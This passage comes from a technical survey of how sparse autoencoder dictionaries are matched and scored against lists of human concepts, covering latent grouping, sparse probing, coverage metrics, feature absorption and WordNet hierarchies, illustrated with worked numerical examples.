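4. Join the latent's firings to the combined prediction by logical OR, so that the prediction is now "yes" wherever any latent picked so far fires.
5. Compute the F1 of the combined prediction against the original labels. If it has not improved, stop and leave the new latent out. Otherwise, add the latent to the group and return to step 2, unless the group already has k latents.

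In this example, a concept has ten positive cases. Latent A fires on five of them with no false alarms, so its F1 is 10/15, or 0.67. Latent B fires on four of the other five with one false alarm, so its F1 is 8/15, or 0.53. Latent C fires on the remaining case, with three false alarms. The table uses F1 as the score in step 2.

| Round | Latent picked | F1 against the residual | Combined prediction | F1 against the labels |
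|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.67 | 5 correct, 0 false | 0.67 |
| 2 | B | 0.80 | 9 correct, 1 false | 0.90 |
| 3 | C | 0.40 | 10 correct, 4 false | 0.83 |

B scores higher in round 2 than it did alone because only five cases remain, and B covers four of them. In round 3, C would cover the last positive case, but its false alarms would lower F1 by more than that case would raise it. The algorithm therefore stops and returns A and B, with an F1 of 0.90. If C had produced only one false alarm, F1 would have risen to 0.91 and C would have joined the group.

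Step 2 can use a different score from step 5. The recommended one is F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), with β = 0.5

Precision matters more at this stage because later latents can supply missing cases but can't remove false alarms. Suppose the dictionary also has a latent D that fires on eight of the ten positive cases, with five false alarms. Its F1 is 0.70, slightly above A's, so a search using F1 would start with D. Even if later latents found the other two cases without adding false alarms, the combined F1 would be only 20/25, or 0.80. With F0.5, A scores 0.83 and D only 0.65, so the search starts with A and reaches 0.90 as before.

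The paper's formula for the final score joins the latents with AND, which appears to be a misprint for OR. A and B never fire on the same input, so with AND their combined prediction would always be "no" and their F1 would be 0. The algorithm box uses OR, as does the later test on edited images, which counts a group as active if at least one of its latents fires.

OR works when each latent covers a different part of a concept's cases, as the breed latents do, but not when the concept requires two latents at once. For example, one of the paper's own cases of splitting has "striped belly" split into a latent for stripes and another for the belly region. In the coloured shapes example, if a dictionary has separate latents for red and for circle, and all four combinations of colour and shape are equally common, either latent detects "red circle" with an F1 of 0.67. Joining them by OR lowers F1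 to 0.50, while AND would give 1. The algorithm would pick one of the two latents and stop at 0.67, because the residual would then be empty.

A group of latents can also match a concept for the wrong reason. Suppose three latents each detect a different species of yellow-bellied bird. Joined by OR, they could match "yellow belly" well, although none of them detects belly colour. The group would miss a yellow-bellied bird of a fourth species, but this would barely lower the score if such birds were rare in the data.

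When step 2 uses F1, the search starts from the best single latent and accepts only improvements, so the group's score can never be lower than the one-to-one score on the same data. A higher score is therefore not in itself evidence of splitting. The size of the group is more informative. With the limit raised from the paper's default of three latents to 20, half of 312 bird attributes needed no more than five, and the paper treats groups of more than ten as a sign that the SAE has not properly learned the attribute.

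### Sparse probing

Sparse probing leaves the combining to a classifier. For each concept, Karvonen and colleagues pick the k latents whose average strength is most different between positive and negative training examples. They then train a logistic regression on the strengths of those latents alone. It predicts the concept when

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ + c > 0

where the zᵢ are the strengths, averaged over the tokens of the text, and training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant c. The score is the accuracy on new texts.

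With k = 1, the classifier only has to learn a threshold for one latent. With more latents, it can combine them in ways that OR can't. If the "red" and "circle" latents each have strength 1 when they fire, the rule z₁ + z₂ − 1.5 > 0 detects red circles. The classifier can also give a latent a negative weight, so that its firing counts against the concept.

SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five labelled datasets. The concepts are professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of Europarl documents, programming languages in GitHub code, and topics in AG News articles. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. For GitHub, Karvonen and colleagues skip the first 150 characters of each file because the classifier's input might otherwise be only a licence notice. Each class makes up at least a fifth of its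 task's texts, so these concepts are far more common in the tests than most concepts are in ordinary text.

All the SAEs did much better than a classifier given k entries of the activation vector itself, which scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. This baseline is easy to beat because single entries tend to be polysemantic. The test separated the SAEs from one another much less clearly, as scores for different types, widths and L0 values fell within a narrow range. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues (2024) also found their probe scores noisy, even with 61 datasets.

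Within that range, Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual L0 values. But the highest scores for single latents came from standard ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. The ReLU design did worse than the others on most of SAEBench's tests. Scores also rose at later layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, so a fair comparison has to use the same layer.

Some of the noise may come from how the method selects latents. Ranking latents by the difference in their average strength favours those that fire strongly, even if rarely. Suppose one latent fires at strength 50 on 10% of the positive texts, another fires at strength 2 on 95% of them, and neither fires on the negatives. The differences are 5 and 1.9, so with k = 1 the method selects the rare latent. If half the texts are positive, that latent gives 55% accuracy, while the other would have given 97.5%.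 Karvonen and colleagues chose this selection method because it is simple and quick, and because Gurnee and colleagues (2023) had found it comparable to more complex ones.

### What a larger k does to the claim

Karvonen and colleagues ran the probes with one, two and five latents and compared SAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), which describes activation vectors using perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variance each explains. The SAEs' lead over PCA grew substantially as the number of latents rose from one to five. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that take several latents. The selection method could also contribute, since a probe with five latents can include a good latent even if it doesn't have the largest difference in average strength.

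A high score with many latents supports a much weaker claim than the same score with one. Suppose each latent in a dictionary is only slightly related to a concept and predicts it correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of five latents would be right 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 would be right 85% of the time. But no latent in the group would mean anything close to the concept, and someone who read the text on which one of them fired would have little chance of guessing what the group detects.

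At the extreme, a classifier could use the whole dictionary. The full set of PCA components contains the same information as the activation vector, so a linear probe on them can do as well as one on the vector itself, even if no component matches the concept. A good score then shows that the concept is linearly readable from the vector, which researchers could have learned without a dictionary.

Reporting the score for several values of k shows the difference. If F1 is 0.90 with one latent and 0.91 with five, the concept mostly has a latent of its own. If F1 rises from 0.55 to 0.91, the information is spread across several latents. Karvonen and colleagues use this to detect splits in their test for feature absorption, where the concepts are the first letters of words. They add latents one at a time, up to ten, and count a new latent as part of the concept if it raises the probe's F1 by more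 than 0.03. For example, if F1 went from 0.80 to 0.88 to 0.89, the concept would have two latents.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, instead fixes a target accuracy and finds the smallest k for which the top k latents reach it. Using the image generator SDXL, he trains classifiers to tell patches that show an object from patches of the same image that don't. The target is 95% of the accuracy of a classifier using all latents, and k can be at most 64. The resulting k measures how concentrated the concept is.

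However, the target is easy to reach for small objects. If an object covers 6% of the patches and the full classifier is 98% accurate, the target is about 93%. A classifier that always predicts "no" is 94% accurate, so a single useless latent would reach the target. A target based on F1 would avoid this.

### Matching codes in a codebook

Matching a code to a concept requires no threshold. Besides their automaton test, Tamkin and colleagues compared codes with neurons on natural text. They collected codes from their language models that seemed to have a simple meaning, such as years beginning with 2. For each code they wrote a regular expression, a pattern that a program can search for, which for those years was a 2 followed by three digits. A code's precision is the share of its firings that match the pattern.

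As with the automaton, they compared each code with the most precise neuron at the same recall. If a code found 30% of the years, for instance, they would set each neuron's threshold so that it also found 30%. This makes the comparison fair, since either detector could otherwise raise its precision by firing less often. On average, the codes' precision was over 30% higher than that of the best neurons.

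This comparison favours codes because Tamkin and colleagues chose codes that already looked interpretable and wrote the patterns to fit them. They acknowledge this bias, but argue that comparing each code with the best neuron in the whole network partly makes up for it. (They give the number of neurons as 410 million, but that is the model's number of parameters; it has far fewer neurons.) A fairer test would start from a list of patterns and look for the best code and the best neuron for each. The result shows that some codes detect simple patterns more precisely than any single neuron, but not how many patterns have a matching code.

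The patterns also cause errors. The pattern for countries lists only some countries and spellings, so when a code or neuron correctly fires on an unlisted one, it counts as a mistake. A code may also fire next to the relevant word instead of on it. In a model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting could fire on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". A token-by-token comparison would count that as two errors, a false alarm and a miss, although the code responded to the right sentence.

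Labels for whole texts avoid the need to locate a concept exactly within the text, but they give less information about any one code. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* compares codes with such labels. Its codebook assigns each word exactly one code based on a model's activation vectors at one layer, and the codes help reconstruct the vectors at a later layer. The labels are positive or negative for film reviews, toxic or non-toxic for online comments, and one of four topics for news articles.

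The study measures a code's purity, which is the share of its words that come from texts with the code's most common label. It also checks whether the same word tends to get a different code when the text has a different label. In the film reviews, "entertainment" got code 137 in a negative review and code 73 in a positive one. Negative reviews supplied 91% of the words assigned to code 137, and positive reviews supplied 97% of those assigned to code 73. The study also measures how much the sets of codes overlap between pairs of texts that share some vocabulary. The table gives the results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

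| Texts | Average purity | Purity expected by chance | Words whose main code differs by label | Code overlap, same label ÷ different label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.69 | 0.50 | 76% | 4.3 |
| Online comments | 0.65 | 0.50 | 32% | 7.6 |
| News articles | 0.35 | 0.25 | 44% | 2.1 |

The codes clearly carry information about the labels. They must depend on more than a word's spelling, because "entertainment" does not always get the same code. A purity well below 1 is expected, because every word is given the label of its text, and a negative review contains many words unrelated to its verdict.

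But the chance values are too low for rare codes. If a code has only five words, each equally likely to come from a positive or a negative review, its expected purity is about 0.69. The study also found codes with a purity of 1, but these could be rare codes. A word that appears only a few times can also get different codes under different labels by chance.

The choice of model also matters, because the version of RoBERTa in the table had received extra training to predict these same labels, which favors separating them in its later layers. Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 had no such training and gave results in the same direction. Even so, an association with "negative review" is not enough to match a code to a concept. Code 137 could represent disappointment, a genre that critics disliked, or a phrase common in bad reviews, and any of these would be associated with the same label.

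## Measuring how many concepts a dictionary covers

Matching gives every concept a score, such as the F1 of its best latent or group of latents. To compare dictionaries, researchers then combine hundreds of scores into one number. They can average the scores, count the concepts that score above a threshold, or weight some concepts more heavily. The same two dictionaries can rank in opposite orders depending on which method they use.

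### Averages, thresholds and weights

Suppose an ontology has five concepts. For dictionary A, the best F1 scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. For dictionary B, all five are 0.60.

| Summary | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the best F1 scores | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Concepts with an F1 of at least 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Concepts with an F1 of at least 0.8 | 2 | 0 |

B scores higher on the mean, which the board-game tests use as their summary, and at a threshold of 0.5, but A scores higher at a threshold of 0.8. Someone could use A to monitor a model for either of its two best concepts. B would be a poor choice for any of the five, because an F1 of 0.60 could mean that 40% of the alarms are false and that the latent misses 40% of the cases.

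The mean equals the area under the curve of the share of concepts covered plotted against the threshold. For A, the share is 1 up to a threshold of 0.10, then 0.8 up to 0.30, 0.6 up to 0.50, 0.4 up to 0.90 and 0.2 up to 0.95. The area is 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.16 + 0.01, or 0.55. Publishing the whole curve would show that the ranking changes at 0.60, which neither the mean nor a count at one threshold shows.

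The mean also gives credit for scores too low to count as a match. If a fraction p of the inputs contains a concept, a latent that is always on has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). For a concept in a fifth of the inputs, that is 0.33.

A weighted average multiplies each concept's score by a weight, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the weights. One option is to weight by frequency. If A's five concepts, in the order above, account for 50%, 30%, 10%, 6% and 4% of all concept occurrences, A scores 0.82. If the order of the frequencies is reversed, A scores 0.28. B scores 0.60 in both cases.

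Weighting concepts by frequency measures how well a dictionary handles a typical occurrence of a concept. This suits safety monitoring poorly, because a rare but dangerous concept would count for almost nothing. Weighting by importance solves this, but somebody has to choose the weights. Equal weights are also a choice, since if an ontology has 120 concepts for dog breeds and one for deception, dog breeds count 120 times as much as deception. Scoring each branch of the ontology separately would help, and "Testing a dictionary against a hierarchy of concepts" discusses how.

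### Unique coverage of land-cover classes

Unique coverage is the number of concepts that at least one latent matches above a threshold, so a concept matched by several latents counts once. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) used it in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* to test SAEs on satellite data. They credit the measure to SAEBench, but it is not among the eight metrics that Karvonen and colleagues describe in that paper, so its origin is unclear.

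An Earth embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for a place from satellite images. Benson and colleagues used two public sets of embeddings for 2024, AlphaEarth and Tessera. Both have one embedding per pixel of 10 by 10 metres, with 64 numbers in AlphaEarth and 128 in Tessera. The SAEs in the coverage test had 1,024 latents, with about 16 active per pixel.

The concepts came from 14 published maps of things like land cover, roads, soils and landforms. The maps have 238 classes between them, of which 159 occurred often enough in the AlphaEarth test sample to score. For each class, Benson and colleagues took up to 2,500 pixels inside it and as many outside, and computed every latent's AUROC, A. They then used the larger of A and 1 − A, so that a latent that is silent on a class and active elsewhere also counts as a match. For a threshold τ, the measure is

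UCov(τ) = number of classes c for which max over j of AUROC±(latent j, class c) ≥ τ

where AUROC± is the larger of the two values.

They scored other representations in the same way, treating each number or component as a latent. Independent component analysis (ICA) separates data into statistically independent components, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) separates it into components that add up without cancelling. The two controls were a frozen-decoder SAE, which has fixed random directions and only its encoder trained, and an untrained random dictionary.

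| Representation | AlphaEarth, 0.60 | AlphaEarth, 0.65 | Tessera, 0.60 | Tessera, 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding | 151 | 147 | 133 | 127 |
| PCA | 153 | 143 | 132 | 123 |
| ICA | 149 | 128 | 115 | 94 |
| NMF | 139 | 114 | 131 | 122 |
| ReLU SAE | 111 | 87 | 74 | 45 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 | 111 | 80 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 | 117 | 98 |
| Frozen-decoder SAE | 129 | 110 | – | – |
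| Untrained random dictionary | 120 | 88 | – | – |

No SAE covered as many classes as the raw embedding. Training seemed to help the BatchTopK SAE, which covered 11 more classes than the frozen-decoder SAE at 0.60 and 6 more at 0.65. But each number comes from a single training run, so these gaps could be partly chance. They are also small compared with the difference in reconstruction, where the trained SAE left 2.7% of the variance unexplained and the frozen one 22%. The ReLU SAE covered slightly fewer classes than the untrained random dictionary, although it reconstructed the embeddings well.

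The raw embedding's lead has a lot to do with how AUROC treats sparse latents. Suppose a latent fires on a share r of the pixels in a class and a share f of the pixels outside it. If its strength carries no further information, its AUROC is

0.5 + (r − f)/2

To reach an AUROC of 0.65, a latent has to fire on at least 30% of the class. With 16 of 1,024 latents active on each pixel, the average latent fires on only 1.6% of pixels. If forest made up 20% of the image and a latent fired on 1.6% of all pixels, every one of them in forest, it would cover 8% of the forest and have an AUROC of 0.54. It would not count as matching forest, even though its precision would be perfect. The values in a raw embedding vary across all pixels, so a weak association with forest is enough for one of them to reach 0.65.

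Unique coverage also lets one unit match any number of classes. Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 groups, and a typical AlphaEarth number matched 12 of those groups, so the raw embedding covers many classes without having a separate number for each. They warn against fixing this by crediting each unit only with its best class. The raw embedding could then cover at most 64 classes, and the SAEs would score higher because they have more units.

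Benson and colleagues also tried a measure that rewards specific latents by adding 1/n to the score for each latent that matches n groups. They rejected it because the frozen-decoder SAE scored higher than the trained one (167.4 versus 149.1), and because even an untrained dictionary's score rose from 16.3 to 133.4 as the number of latents grew from 64 to 1,024.

The classes also overlap. Seven of the maps each have a general class for water, so a single good water latent could raise the count by as many as seven. Unique coverage therefore gives extra weight to concepts that several maps happen to include.

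### Coverage of supervised concepts

Another way to measure coverage is to compare directions instead of firings. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) asked whether an SAE's directions can be combined to rebuild those learned by concept bottleneck models. These models use labels to learn a direction for each human-defined concept, then make their predictions from the concept scores alone.

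The combinations can only add directions, not subtract them, because SAE strengths are never negative. All the vectors that a dictionary can build this way form a cone. For each supervised direction v, the method looks for non-negative amounts a₁ to aₘ that minimise

‖v − (a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ)‖² + λ(a₁ + … + aₘ)

The penalty favours combinations of a few latents. Coverage is then the sum of the squared lengths of the rebuilt vectors, divided by the sum of the squared lengths of the originals. This is a weighted average across concepts, although Rocchi and colleagues don't describe it as one. A concept whose vector is twice as long counts four times as much, and nobody chose these weights to reflect how important each concept is to people.

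The experiments used three image networks, tested on ImageNet and CUB, a set of bird photographs. The table compares trained TopK SAEs with randomly initialised ones. R² measures how well a linear formula predicts the supervised concept scores from the strengths of all the latents, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Network and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
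|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT, birds | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random SAE had much higher coverage in every case. This can happen because random directions spread out, while learned directions tend to cluster where the data are. Suppose a concept's direction is at 90 degrees in a plane, and a trained dictionary has latents at 0 and 30 degrees. If we ignore the penalty, its best reconstruction is a vector at 30 degrees with half the concept's length, so its coverage is 0.25. A dictionary with directions at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees can reconstruct any vector in the plane, so its coverage is 1, although none of its directions is within 40 degrees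 of the concept.

Rocchi and colleagues prove that a random dictionary can inflate coverage under certain assumptions, and they advise against using coverage alone. But they also compare SAE types by coverage, and report that standard and JumpReLU SAEs have the best. On the bird photographs with ResNet-50, both scored about 0.73. The random TopK SAE scored 0.65, at least as high as the other four trained types. With ViT, the random SAE scored higher than all six trained types. High coverage on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a type of SAE has found more human concepts.

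### Concept frequency and dictionary size

A dictionary with a limited number of latents tends to leave out rare concepts. A latent improves the reconstruction only on inputs where it fires. If a concept occurs on one token in a million, even a large improvement on that token barely changes the average loss, and training can reduce the loss more by using the latent for something more common.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2024) measured this effect in SAEs for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers looked for latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that larger dictionaries had latents for rarer names. A name had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents that ever fired. By this estimate, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with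 around a billion latents that fire. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE.

The distribution of concepts could explain this relationship. Suppose the most common concept has frequency c, the second c/2, the third c/3 and so on, as is roughly true of words. If a dictionary used its m latents for the m most common concepts, the rarest concept it covered would have frequency c/m, so reaching concepts half as common would take twice as many latents. Real dictionaries don't follow this pattern exactly, because they also split common concepts and merge others.

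The relevant frequencies are those in the SAE's own training data. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that one SAE design can appear better than another simply because its training data contained more of the tested concepts. For example, an SAE trained on medical texts might have latents for more diseases than one of the same design trained on general text. The survey also notes that languages, scripts and grammatical constructions are unevenly represented in multilingual data. A coverage score would be easier to interpret if researchers also reported how often each tested concept occurred in the training data.

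### Why a concept may have no match

A concept may have no matching latent because the network doesn't represent it, because the network represents it but the dictionary misses it, or because the labels are too poor for any latent to match. A linear probe helps separate these cases because it uses the same labels and activation vectors but doesn't depend on the dictionary. Researchers can then train another probe on the strengths of all the latents to see whether the dictionary kept the information about the concept.

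| Probe on activation vectors | Probe on all latents | Best latent or small group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Poor | The dictionary spreads the concept over many latents |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The dictionary has lost the concept |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The network lacks the concept as a direction, or the labels are poor |

Suppose a dictionary has matches for 600 of 1,000 concepts, and probes on the activation vectors detect those 600 and another 250. Coverage is 60% of the whole list but 71% of the 850 concepts that probes detect. The 60% is more useful to someone who needs the whole list, while the 71% is a fairer measure of the dictionary. Reporting both would also show that 150 concepts need further investigation before anyone counts them as failures of the dictionary.

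Karvonen and colleagues follow this logic in their test for feature absorption, scoring a token only if a probe correctly identifies its first letter, since it would be unfair to expect latents to represent something the probe can't find. Their results for small models may also reflect concepts the network lacks. On tests with labelled concepts, SAEs for a model with 160 million parameters showed very different patterns from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions and spelling.

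A probe can score well even if the network hasn't learned the concept. Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on a language model with a billion parameters and got 94% accuracy with the trained network and 84% with random weights. Much of the information needed for these tasks was already in the input words, and the random layers passed on enough of it for a probe to use. A probe's score is evidence of learning only if it is clearly higher on the trained network than on the random one.

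A good probe score also doesn't show that the labels are correct. If the labels only follow a keyword, as in the earlier coffee example, a probe can score well by detecting the word, while an excellent latent for the drink scores poorly. To catch this, people would have to read the cases where the latent and the labels disagree.

A poor probe score also has several possible causes. A rare concept may have too few positive examples to train the probe, particularly when the activation vector has thousands of entries. The concept may also be present in a nonlinear form or at another layer. Researchers can check these possibilities by collecting more examples, trying a nonlinear classifier and testing other layers. If two careful people can't agree on the labels, the problem is how the concept is defined.

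### Latents that match nothing on the list

Besides counting how many concepts have a matching latent, we can count how many latents match a concept. In the Earth study, Benson and colleagues counted a latent as matching one of their 20 groups if its AUROC was at least 0.65 for any class in the group. In a Matryoshka SAE, 672 latents separated some class at least slightly better than chance, but only 136 of them (about 20%) matched any group. The frozen-decoder SAE had a higher share, 234 of 974 (24%), so a higher share of matched latents isn't a sign of a better dictionary either.

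An unmatched latent may represent a concept that isn't on the list, part of a listed concept (like the latent that fires on 8% of the forest), or a mixture that no person would name. Benson and colleagues stress that a latent that matches no group doesn't necessarily have a single meaning.

Some of the latents that looked like new concepts in Benson and colleagues' study may mostly represent location. The latents that contributed most to the reconstruction tended to follow broad differences between regions of the world. For instance, three latents fired mainly on trees and shrubs, each in a different climate. Of the 2,000 patches of land where one of them was most active, 80% were in tropical rainforest climates. This latent could represent a subtype of forest, and its range matches existing maps of climate and vegetation. But when the researchers divided forest patches into random compact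 regions of the same size, these matched the maps about as well. They conclude that it would take field data to tell whether the latents separate types of vegetation or just parts of the world.

If a score averages over latents, a latent for a real visual pattern that nobody labelled would lower it. Rocchi and colleagues compute one such score by averaging each latent's highest correlation with any supervised concept. They don't expect every latent to match, and look for a small subset that recovers the human concepts. Even with perfect one-to-one matching, a list of 100 concepts could account for only 10% of a dictionary with 1,000 latents.

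### Are SAEs better at finding unknown concepts?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are best at finding concepts nobody listed. They call a concept unknown if researchers couldn't have named it in advance as the answer to their question, though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, everybody knows what surprise is, but a researcher might not know that it makes people click on headlines.

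Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain why results for SAEs have been mixed. In the tasks where SAEs did badly, researchers started with a concept and wanted to detect it, steer a model towards it or remove it. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the activation vectors directly. In the tasks where SAEs did well, researchers had a question and wanted concepts as the answer.

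In one successful case, researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings of headlines, selected latents that predicted how many readers engaged, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word sequences or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

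In another case, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Researchers used a method closely related to SAEs and found that a latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. They then confirmed this by intervening on the model. It would have been hard to guess beforehand which concepts to look for.

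Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, SAEs have strong alternatives when the concept is known. A classifier can use the full activation vector, while an SAE's reconstruction loses some information, and prompting works well for steering because language models are trained to follow instructions. Second, an SAE can produce a list of candidate concepts to search through, which these alternatives can't do.

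The other reason is that an unreliable latent can still be useful for discovery. Once a latent suggests that surprise matters, researchers can label the headlines for surprise directly and no longer need the latent. If the latent had missed half of the surprising headlines, the new labels would still include that half, but a monitor that relied on the latent would miss it.

They also discuss two objections. Some researchers may think the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts, in which case success at discovery isn't a reason to put more effort into SAEs. Peng and colleagues reply that discovery is important in many fields, from auditing models to medicine. Others may think the division is too sharp. Peng and colleagues partly agree, and point to recent work in which SAEs compete with other methods on known concepts, especially when cost matters.

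The argument has a further weakness, because checking a hypothesis catches false discoveries but not missed ones. If no latent responds to surprise, the headline study will not produce a hypothesis about it, and the results will not reveal the omission. This may be acceptable in a search for new hypotheses, where any good one is a gain. It is a more serious problem for auditing, which Peng and colleagues list among the promising uses, because an auditor looking for a model's undesirable behaviours needs to know what the search could have missed.

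The share of known concepts that a dictionary covers gives a rough idea of its overall coverage. If it has latents for only 60% of a list of known concepts, it is probably missing many unlisted concepts too. Its coverage of unlisted concepts is likely to be lower than 60%, because the listed ones aren't a random sample and are probably more common and easier to name.

Testing a large dictionary can produce many false discoveries. If none of 1,000 latents were related to engagement, about 50 would still pass a test at the 5% level. The final check therefore has to be run on headlines that were not used to choose the latents.

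### Who decides which concepts matter?

Every coverage score depends on the list of concepts that people choose to count. Benson and colleagues used both the original map classes and their own 20 groups. Soil types make up 30 of the 238 map classes (13%) but only one group (5%). Landforms make up only 10 classes (4%) but five groups (25%), such as ridges and valleys. A dictionary that covered landforms well and soils poorly would therefore score much higher by group than by class.

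The map classes reflect what Earth scientists and mapmakers have found useful, and the groups reflect one team's judgement about which classes mean the same thing. Neither list is wrong, though a soil scientist would probably want to keep the soil types separate.

In most tests, the choice of concepts also depends on what is available. The concepts in SAEBench come from datasets that already had labels, which is why they include product categories and programming languages. Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge that human-provided concepts are biased and limited by their vocabulary and annotations, and treat a match as agreement with one particular reference. Language models can generate longer lists, but these reflect their training text. None of these methods involves asking the dictionary's users what they need it to detect.

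Those people will need different concepts. A hospital checking a diagnostic model might care most about whether the dictionary has latents for a patient's sex or the brand of scanner, because the model could be relying on them improperly. A safety team might care about deception and weapons, and a linguist about grammatical cases. No single set of weights would suit all three, but researchers could publish the score for every concept along with the average. The hospital could then calculate coverage for its own list and see whether any of the concepts it needed had not been tested.

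## Testing a dictionary against a hierarchy of concepts

Coverage scores measure each concept in an ontology separately, so a dictionary with good latents for "dog" and "terrier" scores well on both even if the two latents never fire on the same image. But the ontology also records that a terrier is a kind of dog, and researchers can test whether the latents reflect this relation.

If a dictionary's latents reflect the hierarchy of concepts, the parent latent ("dog") should fire whenever the child latent ("terrier") fires, because every terrier is a dog. The inputs on which the child fires should be more alike than those on which the parent fires. Siblings such as "terrier" and "spaniel" should be more closely related than two randomly chosen latents.

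The score for a proposed parent latent is the fraction of the child latent's images on which the parent also fires. If the terrier latent fires on 200 images and the dog latent fires on 150 of them, the score is 0.75. A high score can be uninformative, because a latent that fires on 95% of all images would score about 0.95 as the parent of almost any other latent.

SAE training doesn't reward latents for following the concept hierarchy. As in the earlier example of pigs and mammals, the terrier latent may also represent the "dog" part of a terrier, so that the dog latent doesn't activate.

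### Feature absorption in the first-letter task

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this failure in *A Is for Absorption*, using the first letters of tokens as the general concepts, which a program can label from the spelling. A linear probe gives a direction for "starts with s", and a search through the dictionary finds the latent or latents that detect it. A token counts as absorbed if those latents do not activate on it and another latent contributes the letter's direction instead.

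*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied the task to 36 SAEBench dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the latent for "s" had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.77. It missed 682 test tokens, of which other latents absorbed 486. One latent, which fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, absorbed 306 of those 486, including "stasis" and "STOR".

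These figures imply that about 2,970 test tokens began with "s", and that the latent's F1 was about 0.77. If it had also fired on the 486 absorbed tokens, its recall would have been 0.93 and its F1 about 0.86. Absorption therefore lowers the general concept's score but not the specific latent's. A coverage score may then suggest that a dictionary has good latents for many breeds but only a mediocre one for dogs.

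Matching a concept to a small group of latents may not fix this. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Most of the absorbing latents were for single words or word stems. About half of the tokens on which they fire don't start with the letter, so counting the letter as detected whenever its own latent or any absorbing latent fires would also add many false alarms.

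This last finding complicates the usual account, in which a child latent absorbs its parent. One absorbing latent fires on "home" and on translations such as "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause", so it isn't a more specific version of "starts with h". Zhang and colleagues also report that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents they found fires only where its parent does. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an absorbing latent has to fire on tokens where its parent doesn't.

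Absorption also explains only some of the misses. Across the 36 SAEs, 19% of the tokens that a letter's latent missed were absorbed. Of 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that the probe classified correctly but the letter's latent missed, only one was absorbed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the other misses to the language model, which encodes the first letter of these verbs weakly. Researchers therefore can't measure absorption from low recall for a general concept without checking which other latents fired.

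### ImageNet classes in WordNet

The 1,000 image classes of ImageNet are also concepts in WordNet, which makes it possible to ask whether a latent corresponds to a broader category. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, list the classes on which a latent fires and find their lowest common hypernym, the narrowest WordNet concept that includes them all. They then compute two numbers. Lowest common hypernym height is the average number of links from the classes up to this concept, so it indicates how abstract the latent is. Ontological coverage is

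(classes on which the latent fires) / (ImageNet classes under the lowest common hypernym)

Suppose "dog" has 12 breeds below it, and the lowest concept that includes both dogs and, say, teapots has 400 classes.

| Classes on which the latent fires | Classes under the common hypernym | Ontological coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 breeds | 12 | 1.00 |
| 3 breeds | 12 | 0.25 |
| 3 breeds and a teapot | 400 | 0.01 |
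| All 12 breeds and a teapot | 400 | 0.03 |
| 1 breed | 1 | 1.00 |

One stray class ruins the score of an otherwise good dog latent, while a latent for a single class gets a perfect score without capturing any broader category. Olson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend reading coverage together with height. F1 against the best-fitting WordNet concept would be less sensitive to a stray class. With "dog" as the match, a latent for all 12 breeds and a teapot would score 24/25, or 0.96. A latent for three breeds and a teapot would score 6/16, or 0.38, compared with 0.40 without the teapot.

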